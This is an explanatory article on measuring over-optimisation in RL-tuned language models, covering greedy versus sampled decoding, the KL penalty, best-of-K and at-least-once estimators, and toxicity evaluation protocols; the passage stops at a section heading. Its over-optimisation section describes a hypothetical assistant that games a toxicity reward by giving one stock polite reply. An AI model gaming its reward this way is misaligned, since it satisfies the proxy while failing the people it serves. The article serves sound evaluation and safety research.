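# Measuring over-optimisation in RL-tuned language models with greedy decoding and best-of-K sampling

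## What is being measured: policies, decoding and over-optimisation

Reinforcement learning (RL) is one of the main ways developers adjust a language model after its initial training. The model writes outputs, a scoring rule gives each output a number called a reward, and the training algorithm changes the model so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. To check the result, evaluators often have the model write one output per prompt, always taking the most probable next word, and then average the scores. This average takes little compute and makes models easy to compare, but users will usually get a different output from the one scored. Evaluators can learn more by also drawing K random outputs per prompt and looking at the mean, highest and lowest scores and their spread.

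### A language model as a distribution over outputs

A language model takes a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, where a token is a word or a piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary. Multiplying these probabilities step by step gives the probability of a whole output *y* for a prompt *x*:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

In RL terms, a language model is a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) treats the text so far as the situation, the next token as the action, and the text with that token added as the result. From here on, "policy" means the language model seen as a probability distribution over whole outputs for each prompt.

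This distribution is too large to write out. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^94 different replies of 20 tokens. An evaluator can compute the probability of any one reply, but Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024) point out in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models* that sampling is the only practical way to learn about the distribution as a whole.

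### Greedy and sampled decoding

Decoding turns a model's probabilities into text. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token every time, which gives one fixed output per prompt. Sampled decoding draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities, usually after two adjustments. Temperature *T* raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to sum to 1, so *T* = 1 changes nothing and values near zero approach greedy decoding. Top-p keeps only the most probable tokens, as few as are needed for their combined probability to reach *p*.

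Sampling settings that discard implausible tokens help prevent errors that would affect the rest of a response. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, supposes that such tokens hold 3% of the probability at each step. Over 500 tokens, unadjusted sampling is then almost certain to pick at least one of them, and every later token is conditioned on that mistake. However, these settings change the distribution, so any sampled result describes a model together with its settings. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) counts the rule for picking tokens as part of the policy.

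Greedy decoding and sampling can produce very different unsafe rates from the same model. Suppose that, for some prompt, the first token determines whether the reply is safe, and the safe token has probability 0.51 and the unsafe one 0.49. Greedy decoding always returns the safe reply, so the measured unsafe rate is zero. Sampling at temperature 1 returns the unsafe reply 49% of the time, and lowering the temperature to 0.1 only reduces this to 40%. Top-p sampling keeps both tokens at p = 0.9 but removes the unsafe one at p = 0.5.

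Suppose training raises the probability of the safe token from 0.49 to 0.51. The greedy score jumps from completely unsafe to completely safe, although users would hardly notice a difference. If training then raises the probability from 0.51 to 0.99, users see a large improvement, but the greedy score does not change.

Real models show gaps of this kind. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B on 313 harmful requests. With greedy decoding, it gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of them. With 10,000 samples per request, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74%.

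Greedy decoding does not always return the model's most probable whole reply. In the example, suppose the safe first token leads to three roughly equally likely second tokens, and the unsafe first token leads to only one. Each safe reply then has a probability of about 0.17, and the unsafe reply has 0.49. Greedy decoding still returns a safe reply, even though the unsafe reply is the most probable. Karan and Du (2025) construct a similar case with two-letter strings in *Reasoning with Sampling*.

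Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reflection-Window Decoding*, checked whether this happens in practice, using chat questions from the MT-Bench benchmark. They compared greedy outputs with those of beam search, a method that extends several partial outputs in parallel and so tends to find more probable wholes. Greedy decoding consistently fell short, often within a few tokens. Beam search is itself only an approximation, so the true shortfall is at least as large. (More probable did not mean better, though: beam search won only 46.3% of the time against greedy decoding when GPT-4o judged the replies.)

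The greedy output is also not a typical sample. If its token has probability 0.9 at each of 100 steps, sampling reproduces the full sequence about once in 38,000 draws. For some models the greedy output is clearly abnormal. *Training-Free Prompt Selection for Efficient Reinforcement Learning With Partial Rollouts* (2026) reports greedy and sampled accuracy within 1.7 points of each other for Qwen2.5-Math, but 12 to 18 points apart for DeepSeek-R1-Distill. Greedy decoding makes the latter repeat itself endlessly.

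Greedy decoding can still give different outputs for the same prompt. Computers round when they add, so the order of additions can change the last digits of a sum. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that this order depends on which other requests the hardware processes in the same batch. When two tokens are nearly tied, the difference can change which one is chosen. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a test in which one greedy output from Qwen3-8B changed at token 58 when the prompt ran in a batch of eight copies, but matched the original in batches of 32 and 128. The test shows that this can happen, but one prompt is too few to estimate how often.

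### RL tuning and the KL penalty

RL tuning usually starts from a model that can already follow instructions. Developers freeze one copy of it as the reference model and train another.

Reinforcement learning also requires a reward. A program can check the answer to a mathematics problem, but no such program exists for politeness or helpfulness. For these qualities, developers typically ask people to compare pairs of outputs and then train a second model, the reward model, to predict which output people prefer.

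In each round of training, the policy samples outputs for a batch of prompts, and the reward model scores them. The algorithm then raises the probability of outputs that score above a baseline, such as the average score of the other samples for the same prompt, and lowers the probability of those that score below it. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes as the dominant method in early large-scale systems, follows this general scheme and restrains the size of each update.

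With nothing to hold it back, this process can drift into strange text that happens to score well. The usual safeguard is a penalty for moving away from the reference model. Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, give the standard objective, which for a single prompt is

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

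where *r* is the reward, β sets the price of drifting, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

To estimate the KL divergence, we sample outputs from the tuned model, divide each output's probability under the tuned model by its probability under the reference, and average the logarithms of these ratios. The divergence is zero if the two models agree exactly, and it grows when the tuned model often writes things that were improbable under the reference. In the two-token example, raising the probability of the safe token from 0.51 to 0.99 gives a KL divergence of about 0.62, using natural logarithms.

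For a given β, the policy that maximises this objective has a simple form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as tilting the reference model toward high-reward outputs, and notes that an output with zero probability in the reference stays at zero. It matters just as much for safety that an output with nonzero probability in the reference keeps a nonzero probability, as long as rewards are finite. Suppose the safe reply has a reward of 1, the unsafe reply has a reward of 0, and β is 0.25. The best possible policy under this objective still produces the unsafe reply 1.7% of the time when sampled, but greedy decoding never produces it.

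Recent papers differ on how much protection the penalty offers. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) presents the argument that the penalty helps because a reward model learns from the original policy's outputs and is therefore most accurate near them. It also notes that the penalty limits how much the policy can learn. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) is more sceptical. It points to recent large training runs that work without any KL penalty, and argues that staying close to the reference limits the damage from a faulty reward but does not correct the reward. That seems right, so a small KL divergence does not prove that the tuning went well.

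### Over-optimisation

Suppose a company wants its customer-service assistant to answer angry messages politely. It trains the assistant using the negative of a toxicity classifier's score as the reward. Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) used a reward of this form in *The Alignment Auditor* to detoxify models on openings from the public RealToxicityPrompts collection.

The classifier's score is the proxy reward, the score that training maximises. But the company wants replies that deal with the complaint as well as being polite, so it asks staff to rate some of the replies for both. These ratings are a held-out score, a separate measure of what the company wants, and are not used in training or in selecting outputs.

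At first both scores rise because the insults disappear. Then the assistant starts answering everything with "Thank you for your message, we value your feedback." The classifier rates this reply as non-toxic, so the proxy reward keeps rising slowly while the staff ratings level off and then fall. This is over-optimisation, meaning further gains in proxy reward that leave the held-out score flat or make it worse. The definition needs both scores because the proxy reward can rise whether the assistant is improving or getting worse.

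Over-optimisation can occur without training. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits Gao, Schulman and Hilton with showing it both in RL and in best-of-K sampling, which draws K independent outputs for a prompt and keeps the one that scores highest on a specified measure. If that measure is the proxy reward, selection favours outputs that the proxy overrates. Selection also moves the distribution of outputs away from the original model's, but *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) puts the KL divergence between the two at no more than log K − (K − 1)/K, or about 1.8 for K = 16.

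### Why a higher average does not control rare outputs

Even with a perfect reward, training for a higher average gives only loose control over rare outputs, partly because small gains on most replies can outweigh a severe failure on a few. Suppose assistant A scores 0.980 for politeness on every reply, while assistant B scores 0.982 on 999 replies out of 1,000 and zero on the other, where it abuses the customer. B has the higher average (0.981), so an algorithm that maximises expected reward will choose B. To address this problem, Chaudhary and colleagues instead train on conditional value at risk, the average over the worst fraction of outcomes.

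The other part has to do with how the algorithm learns. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) observe in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* that standard RL directly lowers the probability of a bad output only when the model samples it, which happens less often as the model improves. One training run in *Rent-Seeking Language Models* had 600 steps, each with 64 prompts and 8 samples per prompt, or 307,200 outputs. A failure with a probability of one in a million per output would appear 0.3 times on average in such a run, so the model would most likely never sample it. The probability can still fall indirectly, because the model generalises from similar outputs or because other outputs become more likely. I expect this to help a good deal in many cases, but the objective doesn't determine how much.

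Zhao and colleagues tested this on a case small enough to calculate exactly. They trained DistilGPT2, a small language model, on the single prompt "This man is a", with a toxicity classifier as the reward and replies of at most two tokens. They could then compute the total probability of replies containing a word from a list made up mostly of swear words. Standard RL methods reduced this probability quickly at first, then made little further progress. Their own method, which searches for low-reward outputs and makes them less likely, reached a much lower level. Average reward was nearly identical for all the methods, so comparing averages would not have revealed the difference. This setup is much simpler than a deployed assistant, but because the probabilities are exact, sampling noise cannot explain the result.

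### Three questions about a tuned model

An evaluation with greedy and sampled outputs can show what a model usually does and what it does at its extremes. The mean over samples measures usual behaviour more directly than the greedy score does. For the extremes, words like "best" and "max" are confusing because the reply with the maximum toxicity score is the worst one, so it is safer to refer to the highest-reward sample and the highest-toxicity sample.

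The last question is which kinds of output the model can still produce within a stated number of samples. RL can raise typical quality by moving probability onto outputs the model could already produce, which researchers call sharpening, but other useful outputs may become very rare. Karan and Du cite studies in which the original models overtake their RL-tuned versions once each gets many attempts at a problem. *The Best of N Worlds* (2025) likewise describes a drop in best-of-N quality at large N after RL with automatically checkable rewards. The customer-service assistant with its one stock reply is an extreme case, and its greedy and mean scores would both look excellent if only toxicity were measured.

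No single paper sets out this combination of measurements as a named test, so evaluators have to assemble it from several fields. Recording the most toxic of several samples comes from work on toxicity, comparing success rates over many attempts comes from work on reasoning, and pairing a proxy reward with a second score comes from research on reward models. The case for looking at the whole distribution comes from research on unlearning, which tries to remove specific knowledge from a model. Scholten and colleagues drew 1,024 answers to one question and found clearly different distributions in models with identical greedy scores. These fields differ in their usual values of K, sampling settings and scorers, so their published numbers are rarely directly comparable.

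## Computing the mean, maximum and standard deviation, and how they are related

Suppose the evaluator samples *n* outputs for each prompt and scores each one for toxicity from 0 to 1, where higher is worse. *K* is the number of attempts the evaluator wants to know about, such as the 25 replies a user might request in a week. The two can be equal, but a larger *n* gives better estimates.

### Statistics for one prompt and for a prompt set

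Each statistic starts as a number for a single prompt. The figure for the whole prompt set is the average of these numbers.

| Statistic | For one prompt |
| --- | --- |
| Greedy score | Score of the greedy output |
| Sample mean | Average score of the *n* sampled outputs |
| Within-prompt standard deviation | Spread of the *n* scores around this prompt's own mean |
| Expected maximum | Highest score among *K* outputs, averaged over many hypothetical draws of *K* |
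| At-least-once rate | Probability that at least one of *K* outputs reaches a threshold |
| Maximum-mean gap | Expected maximum minus mean |

For a prompt whose sampled outputs score *s*₁ to *s*ₙ, the mean and standard deviation are

$$\bar{s} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i, \qquad \hat{\sigma} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(s_i-\bar{s})^2}$$

Some papers divide by *n* instead of *n* − 1. This lowers the standard deviation by 2% when *n* is 25 and by 11% when *n* is 5.

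*RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan et al., 2020) measured language models' expected maximum toxicity and at-least-once rate, using 25 outputs per prompt and a toxicity threshold of 0.5. *PolygloToxicityPrompts* (Jain, Kumar et al., 2024) added the mean and applied all three measures to prompts in 17 languages, with 10 outputs per prompt. In the languages with the fewest resources, GPT-3.5-Turbo and Aya101 had almost the same average toxicity, 0.216 and 0.212, but GPT-3.5-Turbo gave at least one toxic output for 27% of the prompts and Aya101 for 39%. GPT-3.5-Turbo's toxic outputs may have been concentrated on fewer prompts, or more of its average may have come from scores below 0.5. The averages alone can't distinguish these cases.

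Suppose five sampled replies to one prompt have toxicity scores of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.10 and 0.80. Their mean is 0.192 and their standard deviation is 0.342. None of the replies scores close to the mean, most of which comes from the 0.80 score (0.80 / 5 = 0.16).

### Which end is the maximum

When the reward is minus the toxicity score, as for the customer-service assistant, the highest-reward sample is the least toxic one:

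$$\max_i r_i = \max_i(-s_i) = -\min_i s_i$$

In the example, the highest-reward sample has a toxicity of 0.01 and the highest-toxicity sample has 0.80. A second model whose replies all have a toxicity of 0.01 would have the same best-of-5 reward. Best-of-*K* reward therefore does not measure the toxic tail, and it can only rise as *K* grows, even though the worst reply a user sees gets worse. Evaluators should report both the lowest and highest toxicity among the *K* samples.

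The maximum-mean gap has the same ambiguity. For the five scores and *K* = 3, the expected highest toxicity is 0.513 and the expected lowest is 0.015 (by a method explained below). The gap is 0.321 when measured on toxicity but 0.177 on reward.

### The expected maximum

Let *F*(*t*) be the probability that one sampled output scores at most *t*. The highest of *K* independent scores is at most *t* only if all of them are, which has probability *F*(*t*)^*K*. For scores between 0 and 1, we get the expected maximum by adding up the probability of exceeding each level *t*:

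$$\mathbb{E}[\max] = \int_0^1 \left(1 - F(t)^K\right) dt$$

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) uses the same distribution to prove that the expected maximum of two or more draws exceeds the mean whenever the scores vary. A positive gap between the two therefore shows only that the model's outputs for that prompt do not all get the same score, which is not in itself a sign of a problem.

If the score is simply yes or no, and one output is toxic with probability *p*, the integral reduces to

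$$1-(1-p)^K$$

This is the at-least-once rate for that prompt. Researchers who study reasoning use the same formula for correct answers instead of toxic ones and call the result pass@k. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that pass@k and the expected best-of-*K* reward are identical for yes/no rewards, so results about either one apply to the other.

In practice, the evaluator knows neither *F* nor *p*. The simplest estimate is to draw *K* outputs and record the highest score. This estimate is unbiased, meaning it is right on average over many repetitions, but a single draw of *K* can be far off. An evaluator with *n* outputs can do better by taking every group of *K* among them, finding the highest score in each group, and averaging those scores.

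There is no need to list the groups. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and write *s*₍ᵢ₎ for the one in position *i*. This score is the highest in a group exactly when the other *K* − 1 members come from the *i* − 1 positions below it. The number of such groups is "*i* − 1 choose *K* − 1", out of "*n* choose *K*" groups in total, so the estimator is

$$\widehat{M}_K = \sum_{i=K}^{n} \frac{\binom{i-1}{K-1}}{\binom{n}{K}}\, s_{(i)}$$

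Walder and Karkhanis (2025), in *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, derive it in this way. Each group of *K* is itself a set of *K* independent outputs, so its maximum has the right expectation, and averaging over groups preserves this. They also give a form that avoids the enormous intermediate numbers, in which the weight on *s*₍ᵢ₎ is

$$\frac{K}{n-K+1}\prod_{j=1}^{K-1}\frac{i-j}{n-j+1}$$

For the five example scores and *K* = 2, there are ten pairs. The highest score is 0.02 in one pair, 0.03 in two, 0.10 in three and 0.80 in four:

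$$\widehat{M}_2 = \frac{1(0.02)+2(0.03)+3(0.10)+4(0.80)}{10} = 0.358$$

The estimated gap between the maximum and the mean is 0.358 − 0.192 = 0.166. To find the expected lowest toxicity, we can apply the same weights to the scores in reverse order.

If the evaluator had used only one random pair from the five, the result would have been 0.80 with probability 0.4 and 0.10 or less otherwise, with a mean of 0.358 and a standard deviation of 0.36. Averaging over all pairs removes the variation caused by the choice of pair. *Leak@k* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) proves for an equivalent estimator that this averaging never increases the variance. The variance of a single maximum of *K* equals the variance of the average over groups plus the variance from picking one group at random, which cannot be negative. When *n* = *K* there is only one group, so the two methods give the same result.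 Reisizadeh and colleagues use the estimator to measure whether a model still reveals information it was supposed to forget. They drew 200 outputs per prompt and used the same outputs to calculate the expected maximum for values of *K* from 1 to 128.

The corresponding estimator for the at-least-once rate counts the groups that contain no toxic output. If *c* of the *n* outputs are toxic, it is

$$1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{K}}{\binom{n}{K}}$$

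With a threshold of 0.5, one of the five example outputs is toxic, so the estimate for *K* = 2 is 1 − 6/10 = 0.40.

Putting the observed share of toxic outputs, *c*/*n*, into 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K* gives a biased estimate, which is 0.36 in the example. Simulations in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) confirm the bias. It is always downward, because underestimating *p* lowers the result more than overestimating it by the same amount raises it. The bias can also be large. If exactly one of 25 outputs is toxic, the estimate for *K* = 25 is 0.64, even though that sample of 25 did contain a toxic output.

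Resampling with replacement has the same problem. Gehman and colleagues resampled this way from a pool of 10,000 outputs that models wrote without a prompt. The error should be small for resamples of 100 outputs. But a resample of 10,000 misses the most toxic output 37% of the time, so the right-hand end of their curves is probably too low.

The unbiased estimator isn't always the best choice, however. Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, showed that the version with repeats is biased and derived an unbiased alternative. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2021), in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum*, replied that the unbiased estimator varies more. In their simulated searches for the best training settings, with 15 to 30 attempts for each of two models, using the unbiased estimator led to the wrong choice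 of model more often, and they recommended the biased one.

Their advice suits a comparison based on one search per model. A toxicity evaluation averages over hundreds or thousands of prompts, which reduces random error but not the bias. The bias also makes models look less toxic than they are, so the unbiased estimator seems clearly better here.

The unbiased estimator of the best-of-*K* score needs at least *K* outputs. For yes/no scores, Walder and Karkhanis prove that no unbiased estimator exists when the number of outputs *n* is smaller than *K*. This is because the average result of any estimator based on *n* outputs is a polynomial in *p* of degree at most *n*, while 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K* has degree *K*.

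An evaluator with fewer than *K* outputs per question has to make assumptions. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita, 2026) assumes a flexible family of curves for how the success probability varies across questions, and fits it to all the questions together. When extrapolating from 5 attempts per question to 60 on 3,600 science questions, this method had an average error of 1.4 percentage points on two repeated-attempt metrics, compared with 13.7 for the shortcut. The paper still recommends the direct estimator whenever *n* is at least *K*.

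### How the statistics constrain one another

The mean, standard deviation and expected maximum describe the same distribution, so each limits the values the others can take. They constrain the greedy score much less, because a greedy output that sampling would almost never reproduce can have any score without noticeably affecting them.

If the scores followed a normal distribution, the maximum-mean gap would be a fixed number of standard deviations for each *K*, about 1.97 for *K* = 25. The gap would then add nothing to the standard deviation. Toxicity scores are usually far from normal, with most outputs near zero and a few much higher. But there is a limit that holds for every distribution with a finite standard deviation σ:

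$$\mathbb{E}[\max]-\mu \;\le\; \frac{K-1}{\sqrt{2K-1}}\,\sigma$$

Hartley and David, in *Universal Bounds for Mean Range and Extreme Observation*, and Gumbel, in *The Maxima of the Mean Largest Value and of the Range*, first published this result in 1954. *On cumulative entropies in terms of moments of order statistics* (2020) gives it in the form above.

A short proof shows where the limit comes from. Let *x*(*u*) be the score that a share *u* of outputs fall below. The mean is the integral of *x*(*u*) from 0 to 1. The expected maximum is the same integral with weights *Ku*^(*K*−1), which favour the top of the distribution. The weights average 1, so we can subtract the mean from *x*(*u*) without changing the difference between the two integrals:

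$$\mathbb{E}[\max]-\mu = \int_0^1 \left(x(u)-\mu\right)\left(Ku^{K-1}-1\right)du$$

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the integral of a product is at most the product of the two factors' root-mean-square values. These are σ for the first factor and (*K* − 1)/√(2*K* − 1) for the second.

| *K* | Gap for normal scores, in standard deviations | Largest possible gap, in standard deviations |
| --- | --- | --- |
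| 2 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.06 |
| 25 | 1.97 | 3.43 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 7.02 |

Rare, severe failures bring the gap between the expected maximum and the mean close to the limit. Suppose an output scores 1 with probability 0.05 and 0 otherwise. The mean is 0.05, the standard deviation is 0.218, and the expected maximum for *K* = 25 is 0.723, so the gap is 3.09 standard deviations. If the scores were normally distributed with the same mean and standard deviation, the expected maximum would be 0.48. A gap well above the one for normal scores therefore suggests that toxicity is concentrated in a few bad outputs. An evaluator can make the same comparison for a whole prompt set by averaging the gaps and the standard deviations over prompts, then dividing the average gap by the average standard deviation.

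Scores between 0 and 1 have a further constraint. Squaring such a score can't make it larger, so the average of the squares is at most the mean, and

$$\sigma^2 \le \mu - \mu^2 = \mu(1-\mu)$$

The standard deviation reaches this limit only when every score is 0 or 1. It can be as high as 0.40 at a mean of 0.20, but cannot exceed 0.10 at a mean of 0.01. Successful detoxification therefore tends to reduce the standard deviation, even if the model has not become more uniform in any other way.

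Suppose that tuning lowers the mean toxicity for a prompt from 0.20 to 0.01 and the standard deviation from 0.30 to 0.08. This looks like a sharp loss of variety. But the standard deviation was 75% of its largest possible value before tuning and is 80% of it afterwards. (Toxicity scores are also a poor guide to variety in the text itself, since two completely different polite replies may both score 0.01.)

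A low mean limits the expected maximum too. For scores between 0 and 1, one minus the highest score is at least as large as the product of all the terms (1 − *s*ᵢ), because multiplying by numbers below 1 can only shrink a product. Averaging over independent outputs gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\max]\le 1-(1-\mu)^K$$

This also holds for averages over a prompt set. If the mean toxicity over all prompts is 0.01, the expected maximum toxicity is at most 0.22 for *K* = 25. This upper bound rises to 0.63 for *K* = 100 and almost 1 for *K* = 1,000.

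### Variation within and between prompts

Outputs can differ in toxicity because sampling is random or because some prompts invite more toxicity than others. If *M* prompts have means μ₁ to μ_M and standard deviations σ₁ to σ_M, and each prompt counts equally, the variance of all the scores together splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(s)=\underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\sigma_j^2}_{\text{within prompts}}+\underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}(\mu_j-\bar{\mu})^2}_{\text{between prompts}}$$

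A model that always gives the same reply to each prompt has no within-prompt variance, but its between-prompt variance can be large. Training seeds are a separate source of variation, which can be measured only by repeating the training run.

Published tables don't always make clear which spread they show. Gehman and colleagues list GPT-2's expected maximum toxicity on non-toxic prompts as 0.51, with a standard deviation of 0.22. The 0.22 is the spread of the maxima across prompts, not the spread among the 25 outputs to a single prompt. It also isn't the standard error of the 0.51, which would be below 0.001 with about 77,000 prompts.

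Mixing up the two kinds of variance leads to errors in the at-least-once rate. Suppose that half the prompts never produce a toxic output, and the other half do so with probability 0.08 per output. Averaged over all the prompts, the probability is 0.04. Putting this average into the formula for *K* = 25 gives

$$1-0.96^{25}=0.64$$

But users who enter the safe prompts will never see a toxic output, however often they try. The correct calculation applies the formula to each prompt and then averages:

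$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0)+\tfrac{1}{2}\left(1-0.92^{25}\right)=0.44$$

For larger *K*, the true rate levels off at 0.50, while the pooled figure approaches 1. Pooling always overestimates the at-least-once rate when prompts differ, because extra risk on an already risky prompt adds little to that rate. The shortcut error above comes from noisy estimates for individual prompts and pushes the rate down. The two errors may not cancel if an evaluator makes both.

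A small amount of variation between prompts is enough to cause this. In the example, the total variance is 0.0384, and only 0.0016 of it, about 4%, is between prompts. Most of the variance of a yes/no score with a small *p* comes from the randomness of single outputs, so a small between-prompt share does not justify pooling.

Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, give the same advice for AI agents: calculate the metric for each task first, then average. They also show what pooling does to the precision of the mean. For *M* prompts drawn at random from a larger population, with *n* outputs each, the variance of the estimated mean is

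$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat{\mu})=\frac{1}{M}\left(\tau^2+\frac{\overline{\sigma^2}}{n}\right)$$

where τ² is the variance between prompts in that population and the other term is the average within-prompt variance divided by *n*. Drawing more outputs per prompt reduces only the second term. In a simulation with 20 tasks and 20 attempts at each, Milletarì and Kundu obtained a mean success rate of 0.48 with a standard error of 0.073. Treating the 400 attempts as if they were 400 separate tasks gave the same mean but a standard error of 0.025, which is about three times too confident. If the evaluator cares only about these particular prompts, the τ² term drops out, and more outputs per prompt can make the estimate as precise as desired.

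### Combining the mean and the standard deviation

It can be convenient to have a single number that rises with both typical toxicity and spread. Scholten and colleagues propose the Expectation-Deviation score for quick checks while a model is in development, and have separate statistical bounds for final evaluations. For one prompt it is

$$S_{ED}=\bar{s}+\rho\,\hat{\sigma}_n$$

where the standard deviation divides by *n* and ρ sets how much the spread matters. They set ρ to 2 in their unlearning experiments and suggest adjusting it to the level of risk in each application. The five example scores give 0.192 + 2 × 0.306 = 0.80.

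If scores were normally distributed, the mean plus ρ = 2 standard deviations would nearly equal the expected maximum of *K* = 25 samples. In general, though, this sum is not a toxicity level or a probability, and it can exceed 1. A prompt for which half the outputs score 0 and half score 1 gets 0.5 + 2 × 0.5 = 1.5. Pooling outputs across prompts before calculating the sum would also add the differences between prompts to the standard deviation.

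A more serious problem is that the standard deviation treats scores below the mean the same as scores above it. Suppose model A's outputs score 0.40 nine times out of ten and 0.90 otherwise, while model B's score 0.50 nine times out of ten and 0 otherwise. Both models have a mean of 0.45 and a standard deviation of 0.15, so both have an Expectation-Deviation score of 0.75. However, A's rare outputs are highly toxic, while B's are perfectly polite. For *K* = 25, the expected maximum is 0.86 for A and 0.50 for B.

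The Expectation-Deviation score can improve when a model gets worse. If model B stops giving polite replies and every output scores 0.50, the mean rises to 0.50 but the standard deviation falls to zero, so the score drops from 0.75 to 0.50. The expected maximum cannot fall in this way, because making an output more toxic never lowers the maximum of any group that contains it.

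## Choosing prompts, K, sampling settings and a scorer

Most toxicity evaluations that report a maximum follow the protocol that RealToxicityPrompts introduced (Gehman et al., 2020). Gehman and colleagues split about 100,000 sentences from English web pages in half and used the first halves as prompts. For each prompt, they sampled 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens from a language model, with top-p 0.9. They then scored each continuation for toxicity from 0 to 1 with Perspective API, a free online classifier from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw.

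On non-toxic prompts, GPT-2 had an expected maximum toxicity of 0.51 and an at-least-once rate of 0.48. On the roughly 22,000 toxic prompts, the figures were 0.75 and 0.88. These results are now mainly of historical interest, because GPT-2 had no safety training and the classifier has since changed.

An at-least-once rate can make a model sound much worse than a per-output rate does. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar, 2026) repeated the test on part of the dataset with one output per prompt. About 4.2% of GPT-2's outputs for non-toxic prompts scored above 0.5. If every prompt carried this same risk, 25 outputs would include a toxic one 66% of the time. Gehman and colleagues measured 48%. We would expect a lower figure like this if some prompts are much riskier than others, although the two studies used different versions of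 the classifier.

### Prompts

RealToxicityPrompts contains far more toxicity than ordinary web text. Gehman and colleagues drew equal numbers of sentences from four toxicity ranges, so that rare, highly toxic sentences would make up a quarter of the set. An average over all the prompts therefore doesn't estimate what any group of users would see. Evaluators usually report toxic and non-toxic prompts separately, and some use only the 1,200 or so prompts labelled "challenging" because models readily continue them with toxic text.

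The type of text matters too. Jain and colleagues built their prompts from whole documents, with an average length of about 400 tokens, compared with 12 in RealToxicityPrompts. Models produced more toxicity in response to these prompts than to a sample of real conversations between users and chatbots. Half-sentences from the web don't represent customer complaints well, so the developers of the customer-service assistant would learn more from real customer messages, with a separate set of especially provocative ones. Neither set should include prompts from the RL training, since the model may have learned safe replies to those in particular.

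### K and the number of prompts

The expected maximum can rise substantially with *K*. Gehman and colleagues estimated the expected maximum toxicity of unprompted GPT-2 at 0.44 for 25 outputs and 0.65 for 100.

A difference in *K* can also distort comparisons within one paper. Gehman and colleagues tested several ways of making GPT-2 less toxic. PPLM, which uses a classifier to steer the model as it writes, gave the best results. On non-toxic prompts, its at-least-once rate was 0.17, compared with 0.23 for a version of GPT-2 trained further on non-toxic text. But PPLM took 14 seconds per output, so they drew only 10 outputs per prompt for it and 25 for the other methods. With 25 outputs, PPLM's rate could have been anywhere from 0.17 to 0.37, depending on how evenly the risk was spread over prompts. The smaller *K* may therefore account for PPLM's entire lead.

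The estimators from the previous section prevent this problem. An evaluator with 25 outputs per prompt can use them to calculate the expected maximum at *K* = 5, 10 and 25, and then compare methods at the same *K*. The main *K* should reflect how many replies a user, or a group of users, is likely to see. *K* = 25 is also worth reporting because so many papers use it.

The next choice is how to divide a fixed number of outputs between prompts and samples per prompt. Suppose the evaluator can afford *B* outputs in total and draws *n* for each prompt, which leaves *B*/*n* prompts. The variance of the estimated mean from the previous section becomes

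$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat{\mu})=\frac{n\,\tau^2+\overline{\sigma^2}}{B}$$

For a fixed total number of outputs, the variance of the estimated mean score is smallest when *n* = 1, so an evaluator who wants only the mean should use as many prompts as possible and sample each one once. Estimating the within-prompt standard deviation or the maximum requires more than one output per prompt.

For a fixed number of outputs, drawing more samples per prompt reduces precision, but the loss is often acceptable. In the earlier example, half the prompts never produced toxic outputs and the other half did so 8% of the time. With 10,000 outputs, the standard error of the overall toxic rate is 0.0020 for 10,000 prompts sampled once each and 0.0028 for 400 prompts sampled 25 times each.

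Once *n* reaches *K*, adding prompts usually improves the estimate of the expected maximum more than adding samples per prompt, because the maxima vary so much between prompts. GPT-2's maxima have a standard deviation of 0.22 across prompts, which gives a standard error of 0.011 with 400 prompts, 0.007 with 1,000 and 0.003 with 5,000. A few thousand prompts are enough to detect a difference of 0.02 between two models, and the full 100,000 are rarely necessary.

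### Temperature and length

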